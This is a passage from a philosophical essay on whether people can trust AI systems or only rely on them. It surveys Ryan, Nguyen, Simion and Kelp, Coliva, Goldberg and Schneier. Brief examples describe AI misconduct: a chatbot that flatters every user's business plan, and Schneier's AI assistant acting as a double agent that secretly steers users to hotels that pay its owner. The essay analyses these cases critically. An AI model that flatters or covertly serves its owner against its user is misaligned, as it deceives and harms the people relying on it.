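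The philosopher Margit Sutrop, whose work Freiman surveys, thinks that people could trust a human-like AI but can only rely on AI designed for specific tasks. In her view, trust requires two-way communication in which the trusted party conveys competence, goodwill and commitment. The agent produces the right sentences, but it is disputed whether it conveys anything by them or only appears to.

Ryan argues that AI cannot have goodwill because it cannot feel anything, so nothing matters to it. He calls any emotional response from AI "pre-defined and programmed". That description fits the tenant's agent badly, because a language model learns from very large amounts of human writing, and its makers don't write its replies in advance and can't predict each sentence. But this doesn't show that the agent cares about the tenant, since a system that has learned to write caring sentences may feel no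 more than one that stores them. Russell Hardin, whom Hatherley quotes, said he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if it were programmed to serve his interests. He wanted the other party to take his interests into account because they were his. It is hard to say what would count as evidence that the agent does this, and Ryan takes for granted that AI feels nothing.

A recent version of the third step does not appeal to feelings. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that people can trust objects, as a skydiver trusts a parachute, but says that trusting a person involves more. Pritchard's minimum condition for anyone who passes on information is that they believe what they say. The example, borrowed from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, is a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution accurately and well because it's her job, but doesn't believe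 it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but a pupil who gave up his family's religious beliefs because of her teaching would feel betrayed if he later learned that she didn't believe what she taught.

Generative AI cannot meet this condition, according to Pritchard, because it doesn't understand the language it produces and therefore can't believe or disbelieve any of it, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. The example of the schoolteacher makes the condition plausible, but the claim that generative AI understands nothing, on which this part of the argument depends, is weaker. Pritchard supports it mainly by pointing out that generative AI learns to imitate human thought from human writing, and by citing work from 2019, 2023 and 2025, all of it older than the current models. Children also learn to speak largely by imitation, so the way a system learned does not settle whether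 it understands. Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers disagree and leaves open whether AI agents might one day meet the condition, but doubts it because developers build agents by extending generative AI.

The case against trusting machines is strongest on the question of who should answer for a failure. Hatherley imagines a patient who dies because an AI system misdiagnosed them. Nobody would think it appropriate to blame the system, and people would instead hold its designers, the supervising doctor and the hospital responsible. Bryson explains why the law should do the same. Legal penalties deter people because they suffer when they lose money, liberty or status, and nobody knows how to build an AI system that such losses would deter in the same way. If the law treated AI systems as persons, dishonest companies could use them as shells to escape their own obligations.

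The tenant's agent does not change this. If it misses the deadline, it may produce an apology, but it has no money to compensate her with and no reputation of its own to lose. Its statement that it will file the appeal is no more a promise by the agent than "valid until 6 p.m." on a parking ticket is a promise by the ticket machine, though the ticket may well bind the company that runs the car park.

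But a ticket machine doesn't do anything later because of what it has printed, whereas the agent might work on the appeal all week, turn down a conflicting task and warn the tenant if the court's website goes down. The agent may therefore have a commitment if that is only an undertaking that governs later conduct, and people could test this by watching whether it keeps to its undertakings. It has none if a commitment means owing somebody something. Hawley seems to mean something owed, since she would expect an apology from a friend who failed to turn up for coffee, although she also counts trivial and unwelcome commitments, which suggests a low standard.

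A machine's ability to explain a refusal also does little to show that it has reasons of its own. If Tavani's chauffeur had told him that driving through the junction might kill his wife, it would have been less infuriating, and he could have disputed its reasons. But a sign that reads "No diving: shallow water" also gives a reason, and that reason belongs to whoever put up the sign. To credit the chauffeur with a reason of its own, we would need to know that the danger is what actually stopped it, and its explanation might be wrong about that.

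### Whether people really do trust machines

The fourth step, that people cannot trust AI systems, sounds like a psychological claim, and if so it seems false. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people apply social rules to computers and treat AI systems as if they had intentions. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Some psychologists also distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, which involves judging that the system is sincere and ethical. People make both kinds of judgement about AI.

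Ryan can accept all of this. Coeckelbergh has proposed that people have "quasi-trust" in machines that seem like social beings to them, and Ryan answers that this is simply misplaced trust. The step must therefore mean that such trust is never fitting. Surveys can't refute that claim, but they make its practical consequences more important, because if the argument is right, a great many people are misplacing their trust.

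### Whether the word does harm

The evidence for the three harms in the fifth step is uneven. Ryan says least about the claim that calling AI trustworthy devalues trust between people. Hatherley gives a better reason to worry about AI in medicine. Patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to their treatment. If AI systems come to make the important judgements, patients will have to rely on systems they cannot trust, and may lose some of the trust that made their relationship with a doctor valuable.

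But that loss would come from how hospitals use AI, whatever they call it. Replacing diagnosticians with "reliable AI" would cause the same loss. Hatherley also accepts that little would change if AI became another instrument, like a stethoscope, whose readings a doctor interprets. A patient might then trust his doctor to know when to follow the machine.

Researchers have done more work on whether people hand over responsibility to AI systems. Everett and colleagues describe a simulated flight task in which people who received automated recommendations made more errors, both by acting wrongly and by failing to act, than people who received none. In a simulated drone strike, participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system assisted them. These results are troubling, but the experiments compared having assistance with not having it, rather than different descriptions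 of the assistance, so they don't show that the word "trustworthy" had any effect.

The evidence about the word itself is indirect. Everett and colleagues cite research in which labels affected how favourably people viewed a new concept, and linguistic research suggesting that people carry over features of a familiar word's main meaning when someone uses it in an unusual way. From this they infer that calling AI trustworthy might change whom people hold responsible. The review describes no experiment that tests this directly, for example by describing the same system to one group as "trustworthy" and to another as "reliable", and then asking both who was to blame for an accident.

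Responsibility can also shift when nobody calls a machine trustworthy. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan thinks it would be absurd to excuse a carmaker on these grounds if its self-driving car crashed because of a fault in the car's decision-making. A company that sells a product must make sure it is safe, even if the product sometimes surprises its designers. That is a good answer to Matthias, and it would be equally good if everyone called the car trustworthy.

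Ryan and Hatherley would both prefer the term "reliable AI" to "trustworthy AI", but Metzinger's criticism reveals a weakness in it. He pointed out that an unethical government or company with good, robust AI will be more effective at behaving unethically. Its AI would still be reliable in every sense that the term covers. A company could also call its AI "reliable" as easily as "trustworthy". Ryan does want organisations themselves to be trustworthy, but changing the label would not make them so.

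Some writers would rather keep the word "trust" for AI and explain what they mean by it. *Keep Trusting*, a reply to this argument, treats trust in AI systems and interpersonal trust as distinct notions that share a core. *Trust in Medical AI*, a paper about diabetes apps, identifies that core as reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability to risk. This removes the conceptual objection as long as readers notice which notion a writer is using, though it is less clear that patients would.

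Banning the word "trust" for machines would also rule out "distrust", which critics of the word seldom mention. If nobody can trust a machine because it has no commitments, then on Hawley's definition nobody can distrust one either. A job applicant who said she distrusted the software that rejected her would be making the same mistake as a recruiter who said he trusted it. She could still call it unreliable, but it may be very reliable at doing something she objects to.

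*Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026), which draws on experience in Singapore, makes a more modest recommendation. It advises health policymakers to emphasise reliability, because what matters about a clinical tool is whether its results are valid and useful. It allows some talk of trust, and warns mainly about cases where treating a tool as human could harm users, for instance psychologically. The present evidence supports little more than this. Freiman, who is sympathetic to the argument, expects people to keep using the phrase "trustworthy AI" whatever philosophers say.

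### Why constant checking does not follow

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that people should check everything an AI system does. On Ryan's view, nobody can trust a lift either, but hardly anyone inspects the cable before riding in one.

Ryan denies that the argument gives us a reason to distrust AI, and quotes Karen Jones's remark that "various forms of relying on and taking for granted" lie between trust and distrust. Pepijn Al thinks it would be unwise to refuse to use AI systems because we cannot trust them. People can also trust or distrust wrongly, and *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, a paper on medical AI, classifies cases of both.

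Hatherley goes further than either, arguing that if an AI system became better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors would have an obligation to defer to it or to bring their judgements into line with its own. In 2020 the evidence for such systems was promising but thin. A review had found that AI matched clinicians on certain diagnostic tasks, but only 14 of the 31,587 articles its search returned compared the two on the same set of cases. Hatherley sees no conflict between denying that anyone can trust an AI system and requiring doctors to accept its diagnoses. A doctor who checked a more accurate system against her own opinion, and overruled it whenever they disagreed, would make more mistakes than if she deferred to it.

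People who disagree about the word "trust" can still agree about what to do. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends trusting AI systems that nobody can explain if there is a sound inductive basis for doing so, such as a long record of success. Ryan would say that such a record supports only reliance. Both could conclude from the same record that a hospital may use the system without repeating its work.

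A rule of constant checking therefore needs a further premise. Station clocks already count against a general ban on unchecked belief in things that people cannot trust. A more plausible premise would be that a particular system fails so often, or in ways so hard to notice, that checking its work prevents enough harm to justify the effort. That could be true of the tenant's agent, and even of a human clerk whom the tenant trusts completely, but false of a pocket calculator. It depends on facts about each system and task, which the philosophy of trust can't supply.

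Another possible premise is about rights. A patient may be entitled to have someone answer for a diagnosis, however accurate the machine that made it. The persons-only view does help here, because it explains why the machine cannot be that someone. But answering for a decision is different from checking it beforehand.

Bryson argues that people should not need to trust AI systems, because engineers can build them so that humans remain accountable for what the systems do. Society already holds banks and governments to account, although the brains of the people who run them are much harder to inspect than software. Bryson proposes that developers record what code they wrote, when and why, and which data and software libraries they used. They should also test a system before release, monitor it afterwards, and be liable for any damage unless they can prove that they took this care. Bryson's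 model is the driverless car. According to Bryson, the public learned within a week of every fatal crash up to 2018 what the car had detected, how it had interpreted this and why it had acted as it did. This was possible without anyone approving each turn of the wheel, as long as the car kept a record and its maker had to answer for what the record showed.

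## The case that objects and machines can be trusted

Philosophers who defend trust in objects and machines attack different steps of the argument that only persons can be trusted. Most accept that trust is more than reliance, but deny that the extra element has to be goodwill, a commitment or the ability to answer for a failure. Some say that machines have obligations of their own. One thinks that looking for an extra element was a mistake. They also disagree about whether trusting an object is ever a good idea, and one argues that people do trust ladders but shouldn't.

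### The rope and the ground

A novice climber halfway up a wall relies on her rope, since nothing else will stop her fall if she slips. She has read that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use, and she believes it, but she still tugs at the rope before every move and keeps telling herself that it will hold. In Nguyen's view, she does not trust it yet. An experienced climber relies on the rope just as heavily but never thinks about it, so she can concentrate on the next hold.

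Trust in this sense is an attitude of not questioning that something will do its job. Nguyen models it on the way people stick to decisions. Someone who has decided where to eat tonight doesn't reconsider over a small change in his bank balance, though he would if the restaurant caught fire. Likewise, a person who trusts a rope is disposed to accept that it will hold and to brush aside doubts about it. Both dispositions come in degrees, and strong enough evidence can overcome them. On this account, a rope can be trusted without having motives or making commitments, so the second step of the argument is false.

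A walker can take any of Hawley's three attitudes towards the ground. He trusts a pavement when he walks along it thinking about something else. He distrusts a muddy field full of gopher holes and tests every step, even though he has to put his weight somewhere. He neither trusts nor distrusts an ordinary hiking path, where he walks without much worry but looks down as soon as the path gets bumpy.

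Much of the trust between people may also be of this kind. After another driver lost control and hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen's opinion of the average driver did not change, and he still had to rely on other drivers to stay in their lanes, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. A toddler who eats whatever his father hands him is an even clearer case, because he trusts his father but is too young to have views about his father's commitments.

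People can have good evidence that something is reliable before they trust it. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has beginners climb slightly above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until falling bores them, then do the same from a little higher. A beginner usually has good reasons to rely on the rope before she starts, but after enough falls she no longer needs to remind herself of them.

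Someone who trusts in this sense can still ask general questions about what she trusts. A psychologist who studies how memory fails can trust her own memory, as long as she acts on what she remembers about breakfast or a doctor's appointment without wondering whether it is true. She would lose that trust if she began habitually questioning particular memories as they came up.

### How an object can let someone down

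Ryan used betrayal as a test for trust, and lifts and computers seemed to fail it. Nguyen accepts the test but thinks some objects pass. He quotes Betty Berzon, who lived through a strong earthquake and wrote that being betrayed by the ground felt like "the ultimate treachery". She still had to rely on the ground afterwards, so she must have lost something other than reliance.

Nguyen's explanation starts with the body. People feel betrayed by a failing memory or shaking hands, although body parts can't make promises. The hands had worked as part of the person and no longer do. Tools can become part of what someone does in much the same way. Nguyen would react sharply if his car's steering failed, but would only be annoyed if a bookshelf collapsed. He might be furious if his university's payroll staff let him down, but he would not feel betrayed, even though they have a duty to him. He concludes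 that betrayal depends more on how closely we have joined something to our own activity than on whether anyone has broken a commitment.

Bookshelves are a problem for Nguyen's account. Hardly anyone questions whether a shelf will hold, so by his definition people trust their shelves, yet he says they don't feel betrayed when one collapses. He defines trust as not questioning a thing, but he explains betrayal by the thing having become part of oneself, and these are different even though they often go together. He could answer that a shelf is only slightly integrated into its owner's life, so the owner feels only slightly betrayed. But then feeling betrayed shows how integrated a thing is, and it is no longer much of a test of whether someone trusts it.

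Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, proposes a lower standard than betrayal. A teacher who trusted a student to attend an online office hour is slightly annoyed when the student doesn't show up, but "betrayal" would be far too strong a word. Viehoff suggests that broken trust always brings surprise at the sudden reversal of a reasonable expectation. A violinist whose bow fails mid-concert feels this surprise too, but so does a picnicker who gets soaked after a good forecast. Nguyen himself observes that people rarely feel betrayed by the weather, so surprise may be necessary for feeling betrayed, but it can't be sufficient.

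### Ladders and social robots

Tallant (2019), in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, agrees that people trust inanimate objects and argues that this challenges the standard accounts, which leave no room for it. Someone can trust a ladder to hold his weight. But as Viehoff explains Tallant's view, such trust comes from wrongly crediting the ladder with features that only agents have, and a fully informed person would speak of trusting it only as a metaphor. Tallant therefore rejects the fourth step of the argument if it means that people cannot trust objects, but he can accept it if it means only that such trust is never fitting.

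This diagnosis may fit a man who kicks a ladder and calls it a traitor, as though it were an agent. But an experienced climber doesn't mistake her rope for an agent. She knows exactly what a rope is, and that's part of the reason she doesn't worry about it.

People make the mistake much more easily with machines that talk or have faces. Coeckelbergh, whose idea of quasi-trust Ryan dismissed as misplaced trust, focuses more on how a robot appears to the people who live or work with it than on what is going on inside it. On this view, a kind of trust can exist even when the robot only appears to have goodwill or commitment, which is another way of denying the second step. He also concluded that designers should adjust both the appearance of robots and what people expect of them.

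This seems right as a description, and it explains why people react to a talking robot in a way they don't react to a toaster. It is much less useful as a guide to whom or what to trust, because a manufacturer can quickly give a machine a warm voice without making its answers more accurate.

### What a machine is supposed to do

People swear at cars that won't start. Nickel (2011) argues in *Trust in Technological Systems* that this would make little sense if they had only predicted that the cars would start, because a failed prediction should leave them puzzled or curious. A man who bets on heads has no reason to be angry with the coin if it lands tails, but he may reasonably be irritated with the same coin when a vending machine won't register it, because coins are supposed to buy things.

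For Nickel, trusting a technology means judging it worth relying on and feeling entitled to its performance. It ought to work, since that is what it is for. This "ought" need not give the user a right against anyone. Someone who saves a document feels entitled to find it on the disk the next morning, even if nobody has a duty to make sure it is there. So trust adds a normative expectation to reliance, and people can have that expectation of a thing that has no motives.

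The coin is good evidence for such an expectation, because the man loses money or a snack either way, but the coin fails in only one of the cases. Nickel also cites research on infants, whose anger helps them master their physical surroundings, but this is weaker support. A baby who screams at a jar that won't open probably has no idea what jars are supposed to do, and some anger at machines may be equally simple frustration. Nickel claims to have shown only that people feel entitled and that this feeling explains their reactions, not that it is ultimately legitimate. Similarly, a philosopher who thinks that nobody deserves blame can admit that people blame each other all the time.

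Simion and Kelp's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) makes the stronger claim that machines can deserve trust. It defines trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and a stronger disposition means greater trustworthiness. A trustworthy babysitter reliably feeds and watches the children because those are a babysitter's obligations. Machines get obligations from their functions, much as a heart ought to pump blood although it has no goodwill towards anyone. This account avoids the psychological requirements of the second step. It also denies the third step, at least if obligations can take the place of commitments.

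An artefact can have a function because its designer intended it to do something, or because earlier things of its kind did something useful that helps to explain why people still make them. A knife has the function of cutting for both reasons. If designers made a cancer-detection system crash whenever it encountered an ordinary tumour, it would work exactly as they intended, but it would plainly be less trustworthy than a rival that found the tumour. Simion and Kelp can explain this difference. On their view, such systems continue to exist because they find tumours, and this function overrides the designers' intentions when the two conflict.

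They use the same example against a version of Hawley's account in which a machine's commitments come from its design, since the crashing system keeps all of those commitments. They also question Hawley's view that avoiding commitments one won't fulfil is enough to make one trustworthy. A self-driving car that refused every destination would avoid all such commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

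The account depends on what "ought" means. Dong-yong Choi objected that having a function doesn't oblige a thing to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* that a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs has breached no obligation. This narrows the obligation but doesn't show that it is the kind that matters for trust. When we say that a heart ought to have pumped, we mean that something is wrong with it, whereas when we say that a babysitter ought to have stayed with the children, we mean that she has wronged somebody. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) make a related objection in *Beyond the algorithm*, that obligations seem to require a degree of agency that present AI systems lack.

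Kelp and Simion answer the objection that machines can't be trusted because they can't betray us. They start from Hawley's example of a colleague who brings too much lunch. You can predict that there will be leftovers, but you aren't entitled to demand them, so the colleague doesn't betray you by not sharing. If betrayal only requires the failure of an expectation that some norm supports, then AI systems can betray us, because norms apply to how they function. Kelp and Simion also doubt that trust requires the possibility of betrayal, since the official motto of the United States is "In God we trust" and many believers think that a perfectly good God could never betray them.

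Neither reply would convince Ryan, who could accept that AI systems have functions and still call this a theory of good working order rather than of trust. That objection would be a little unfair, because the account distinguishes trustworthiness from mere predictability. A thermostat jammed at thirty degrees is completely predictable, but it is not doing what thermostats are for.

### Trust before reasons

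A pupil reads in a textbook that water boils at about 100°C. He hasn't checked the book, and to check it he would need words, numbers and thermometers, which he learned about from other people and other books. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) takes the textbook example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. Wittgenstein compared the things we don't doubt to the hinges on which a door turns. We can investigate almost anything, but only if we leave something else undoubted while we do it.

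Coliva concludes that trust comes before the ability to weigh reasons. It is a basic stance of openness that people take towards other people, their own senses and memory, and objects and artefacts such as textbooks. On this view, trust is not reliance plus something more. Goodwill and commitment often accompany trust between people and explain why they resent being let down, but they are not part of trust itself. This undercuts the first step of the argument that only persons can be trusted, because there is no extra element for machines to lack.

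It is also a serious objection to the view that we should believe nothing until we have checked it, since nobody could have learned to check anything that way. But it shows only that we must trust something, and an adult trying out a new chatbot already has a language, a memory and other sources to check it against. A small child who learned her first facts from an AI tutor would be closer to the pupil with the textbook. Coliva accepts that when the stakes are high, it may be wise neither to trust nor to distrust a person until we find out whether they deserve trust. This is close to Wylde's rule of verifying first.

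### Four hard cases

Song and colleagues raise an objection to accounts that extend trust to artefacts. If people can trust something as simple as a thermostat, trust may seem to add nothing to reliance. For Nguyen, the difference between trust and reliance lies in the person. A woman who gets up twice a night to feel the radiator relies on her thermostat without trusting it, while her husband, who sleeps through, trusts it. Herman Tavani, who imagined the robot chauffeur, also allows trust in simple devices but ranks trust by the trusted thing's capacity for ethical action. In the version of this ranking that Song and colleagues describe, a thermostat is at the bottom, where trust rests on predictable behaviour, and beings with consciousness and intentions are at the top.

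A search engine is a harder case because it affects how its users think. When Nguyen trusts Google, he lets the order of the results direct his attention almost as his own mind would, usually with no idea what produces that order. Thousands of researchers and institutions build the engine's components, many of which depend on further components, and any of them may change without his noticing. This is still trust in Nguyen's sense, like that of the climber who has stopped asking whether her rope will hold. But he has also handed over some of the decisions about what to look at, and he runs a greater risk of being steered without noticing.

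Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan to open a bakery, and it calls the plan brilliant, as it does everyone's. She may well stop asking whether the praise is deserved, and then she trusts the chatbot in Nguyen's sense. Its warmth also makes it a likely object of Coeckelbergh's quasi-trust. Neither account implies that she has been misled. Nickel's account can imply this if the company sells the chatbot as a business adviser, because then it is supposed to point out problems such as the rent.

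Simion and Kelp's verdict depends on why such chatbots continue to exist. If people keep using them for good advice, this one has failed in its function, but if people return for the compliments, flattery may be its function, which it performs very well. Carter (2023) wrote in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT for conversational fluency, even where fluency conflicted with accuracy. That was an early version, but a company could build a chatbot of this kind at any time. Simion and Kelp could reply that functions come from benefits and that flattery isn't a benefit. But then they would need an account of what is good for the woman, which they can't get from describing how chatbots have succeeded.

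The problem is most acute when a machine does a harmful job well. Carter's example is YouTube's recommender system, which was optimised to keep people watching and which researchers have linked to the spread of conspiracy videos. Carter argues that if the only functions that matter for trustworthiness are those that represent things accurately, such as spotting tumours or recognising faces, then AlphaCode, a system built to write useful computer programs, doesn't qualify as trustworthy, which seems too strict. But if every function matters, the recommender is as trustworthy as it could be, provided that it keeps people watching.

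Kelp and Simion accept most of the second result. They say the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, since that isn't its function. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly carries out the killings his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, even though what he does is abhorrent. Moral norms may give us reason to modify the recommender or stop using it, but in their view these norms don't affect how trustworthy it is. They reject the suggestion that its human-like role in social life gives it moral obligations, since the factory machines that replaced workers would then have them too.

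Their position is consistent, but it makes calling something trustworthy less informative. The boss has a reason to trust the gang member, but the gang member's victims don't. Likewise, the recommender's success at keeping people watching gives YouTube a reason to rely on it, but not a viewer who wants to learn about vaccines. On this account, being told that an AI system is trustworthy doesn't help a user until she knows what it is trustworthy at and whether she wants that done to her.

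### Whether these accounts change the subject

Defenders of the persons-only view can grant that all of these attitudes exist but deny that they are trust. They may say that climbers do stop worrying about ropes, but that this is confidence or habit, and calling it "trust" only changes the subject. Song and colleagues add that extending trust to objects owes much to Western philosophy and language. The Confucian virtue of *xin*, roughly trustworthiness, concerns people who keep their word and can also judge when keeping it would be wrong. For example, someone who has promised to help a friend should not do so after learning that the friend has committed murder. A rope cannot make such judgments, so it could not have this virtue. Other languages give the opposite impression, however. Coliva points out that in Italian, *affidabile* means both "trustworthy" and "reliable".

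Usage therefore won't settle the matter, and Nguyen doesn't rely on it alone. He thinks there are at least two kinds of trust. One is trust in an agent's goodwill, responsiveness or commitment, and the other is the unquestioning attitude. He doesn't want to replace the first with the second, and people often have both, as when someone stops questioning a friend because she knows he cares about her. The two belong together because both let people do more than they could alone. Karen Jones imagined a world in which everyone behaves morally and predictably but nobody responds to being counted on. People there would be safe, but they could not enlist one another's help. Nguyen adds that we can also do more by giving something a direct role in our thoughts and actions without checking it each time. Even if earthquake survivors are only speaking metaphorically when they say the ground betrayed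 them, he wants to know why they choose that metaphor.

This is a good answer to the charge that he has changed the subject, but it doesn't remove every conflict. If Kant's neighbours stopped wondering whether he would appear, they trusted him by Nguyen's definition, but merely relied on him by Baier's. Viehoff thinks such cases make it hard for both sides to be right about a single concept, and recommends asking which concept would serve us best. A concept of trust should separate trust from reliance, help to explain cooperation, make sense of how people feel when trust fails, and leave room for distrust. These requirements can be revised if some turn out to matter less than others, as a company designing earphones might revise its own list.

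By these standards, Viehoff finds neither concept clearly better, as long as everybody knows which one is in use. A concept restricted to agents helps people notice who will respond to being counted on, while a wider one helps them notice what they have stopped checking. The danger is in mixing the two. The woman with the bakery might say she trusts her chatbot, meaning only that she no longer checks its answers, and then start expecting it to care whether she goes bankrupt. Ryan and Pepijn Al fear this kind of confusion. Viehoff does not think it settles the dispute, and counts the loss of "distrust" as a drawback of restricting the concept to agents. With Nguyen's concept, the rejected job applicant can distrust the software by refusing to take its competence for granted.

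### Why coherent trust can still be unwise

If trusting means not questioning, people can trust machines, and a zero-trust rule forbids it. In this sense, the finance manager would trust the AI agent that reports the chairs have arrived if she had got out of the habit of asking whether its reports were true. The rule for belief requires her to ask every time, even if hundreds of accurate reports have given her excellent evidence, as hundreds of safe falls gave the climber.

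A psychologist who studies memory can question its reliability in general and still rely on particular memories without question. Similarly, suppose a hospital audits its diagnostic system every three months and its doctors accept each result in between. The doctors trust the system in Nguyen's sense, because they question it in general but not its particular results, and they are breaking a rule that requires a check on every result. Whether they are wrong to do so depends on how often the system fails and how much harm the audits would miss. Their trust can be coherent whatever the failure rate and the harm, so an advocate of zero trust can accept Nguyen's whole account and still recommend checking.

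Nguyen also gives some reasons for caution. He compares trust to a country opening its borders, which makes both trade and invasion easier. He and his wife buy whatever is on their shared online shopping list without question, so anyone at Google who could alter the list could also alter what they buy. When people or machines accept each other's output without checking it, one error can spread through all of them. Nguyen calls people technologically gullible if they eagerly build every new device into their lives without thinking about what they are letting in.

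A case for trusting a particular machine therefore has to come from somewhere else, and most of these accounts don't provide one. Tallant thinks we shouldn't trust objects at all. Coeckelbergh explains why a robot attracts trust, not whether it deserves it, and Viehoff asks which concept to use. Nguyen gives a general reason to trust some things, which is that people have limited attention and some tasks leave no time for checking. When one member of a close-knit army unit shouts "Duck!", the others need to duck immediately. But trust frees up attention whether or not it is deserved, as it does for a climber who doesn't know her rope is rotten.

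Simion and Kelp come closer, since a machine that meets its obligations is at least a candidate for trust. Even so, Kelp and Simion deny that trustworthiness is enough to make trust permissible. If a prankster surrounds a trustworthy person with false evidence that he is a crook, nobody ought to trust that person. They also argue that AI systems are much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, so people who refuse to trust these systems may come to harm. That is a strong reason to use the systems, but like Hatherley's argument for deferring to them, it is based on their accuracy and not on an account of trust.

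Nickel gives the most direct positive reason for trusting machines. Nobody could lead a normal life if they demanded a justification before each use of a tap, a lift or a light switch, so people are entitled to rely on such technology unless they have a specific reason for doubt. This argument works best for familiar devices that people can hardly avoid. It gives much less support for relying on a new AI agent that its owner could easily do without.

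The climber's practice falls suggest what better support would look like. They give her evidence about the rope she will use tomorrow, though she must also consider its age and how roughly people have treated it. A search engine or a chatbot can change overnight without anyone telling its users. If it does, a year of good answers is partly evidence about an earlier version.

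## Trusting the people and institutions behind a machine

A father takes his daughter's temperature with a new digital thermometer. It reads 37°C, so he sends her to school, though she has a fever of 39°C. Resenting the thermometer would be silly, but he could fairly complain to the manufacturer if it had never calibrated the device, or to the pharmacy if it had sold him a recalled model. If he had left the thermometer on a radiator all winter, he could only blame himself.

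According to the makers view, trusting any machine means trusting the people and institutions that build, sell, run or regulate it, and when it lets us down, our complaint should be against them. Its supporters agree with Ryan that a machine cannot betray anyone, but they accept that people can still say they trust machines, as long as they remember whom they mean. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024), a review of medical ethics, calls talk of trusting a machine a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it.

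### What people may expect of makers

Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, applies this idea to instruments that give people information, such as clocks and thermometers. Making and using them are social practices, and one of their norms is that the instruments should be reliable. Someone familiar with such a practice can infer that people probably follow its norms. The father therefore had a reason to believe the reading, although he had not tested the thermometer and knew nobody at the factory.

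When an instrument gives a wrong reading, Goldberg asks whether its makers failed to meet an expectation that the user was entitled to have of them. The answer determines whether the user's belief was justified, so whether the father's belief about his daughter was justified may depend on what strangers did in a factory. Upkeep can matter too. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, a man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. If he was entitled to expect someone to keep the clock going, that person's neglect affects whether his belief was justified, just as a manufacturer's would. This explains why travellers are not reckless to rely on a station clock, since the railway company has the job of checking it for them.

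Ryan reads the eBay example as a case of bidders trusting the company and not its software, which fits this view. If a winning bid vanished, the bidder would expect eBay to put things right, and would not be satisfied by an apology in an error message.

People also use products from companies they distrust. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, suggest that users rely on a technology and trust its supplier, and that they can do one without the other. A woman who despises an airline may still board its plane because she trusts the inspectors who can ground it. This fits the makers view if the inspectors count among the people behind the plane. But if her employer makes her use software from a company she distrusts, she may use it without trusting anyone behind it.

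### Services that seem like friends

The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks people often trust companies in the wrong way. In *AI and Trust* (2025), he separates interpersonal trust, which is based on a friend's character, from social trust, which is confidence in how strangers will behave. Morals and reputation support the first, while laws and security technologies support the second. Either a friend or the post office can take a parcel across town, but only the post office's way of working can grow into a worldwide delivery service. An Uber passenger knows nothing about the driver's character, but the app tracks them both and each depends on the other's rating.

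Schneier worries that people treat companies as friends when they are services, and that AI will make this mistake much easier. An AI assistant talks like a person and may know its user's moods and private affairs. He fears that it will also be a double agent, appearing to work for its user while secretly working for its owner. If it recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether the hotel is the best deal or has paid the AI company.

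The makers view explains this case better than accounts based only on the machine. An assistant that steers travellers towards hotels that pay for this is doing what its owner wants, and a zero-trust payment system would let the booking through because the traveller authorised it. The problem is that a company offered to work for the traveller but secretly worked for someone else.

Schneier wants governments to limit how far AI services may spy on and manipulate their users, with penalties large enough to change companies' behaviour. He complains that the European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems instead of the people behind them. That seems a little unfair, since a rule about a product still binds whoever sells it, but he is right that fines can deter only the people behind a system.

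Most of what Schneier calls social trust would count as reliance in the philosophers' sense. He describes corporations as "precisely as immoral as they can get away with", so he is asking the law to make AI companies something like Potter's employer, who behaves well only because he fears legal penalties. A traveller who only wants an honest recommendation might settle for such a company. But fear of a penalty affects only conduct that somebody might detect, and a slight bias towards hotels that pay the company is hard to detect.

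### Networks and relationships

Recent versions of the makers view extend trust to more parties. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (2025), argue that trustworthiness belongs to a network that includes an AI system, its designers, the companies that distribute it and its regulators. They hold that the system itself can be called trustworthy only by analogy with trust between people. When we trust an output, in their view, we are really trusting the process that produced it and the people who organised that process.

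*Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes a case that fits this account well. Health programmes chose patients for extra care using software that estimated people's needs from past spending on their care. Black patients used health services less than white patients, even when they had insurance, so the software underestimated their needs. It could have made this error without malfunctioning. The patients' complaint is against the people who chose spending as the measure and those who adopted the software without questioning that choice.

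Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, describe trust in AI as trust in relationships between people that the AI mediates. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. On their account, a chatbot's user has an indirect relationship with its developers, with the company that deploys it and even with lawmakers. If designers encourage an emotional attachment that leads to deception, they violate norms of honesty and respect. So even if flattery is the chatbot's function, the woman with the bakery plan can complain that the people who built it to flatter her have treated her dishonestly. That complaint was hard to support on Simion and Kelp's account.

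It is less clear that she has the kind of relationship with these people that could support trust, since she doesn't know who they are and they don't know she exists. Amugongo and colleagues recommend that developers work with communities over many years, which could create real relationships with a clinic or a school, but hardly with everyone who downloads a chatbot. They also accept that people who have suffered surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust an AI system that meets every formal requirement.

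### The old rope

Nguyen argues against Goldberg's view with the example of a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope. Even if the manufacturer was skilled and honest, the climber needs to know whether this particular rope is still sound after years of falls and rough handling, so she can trust the manufacturer completely and still throw the rope away.

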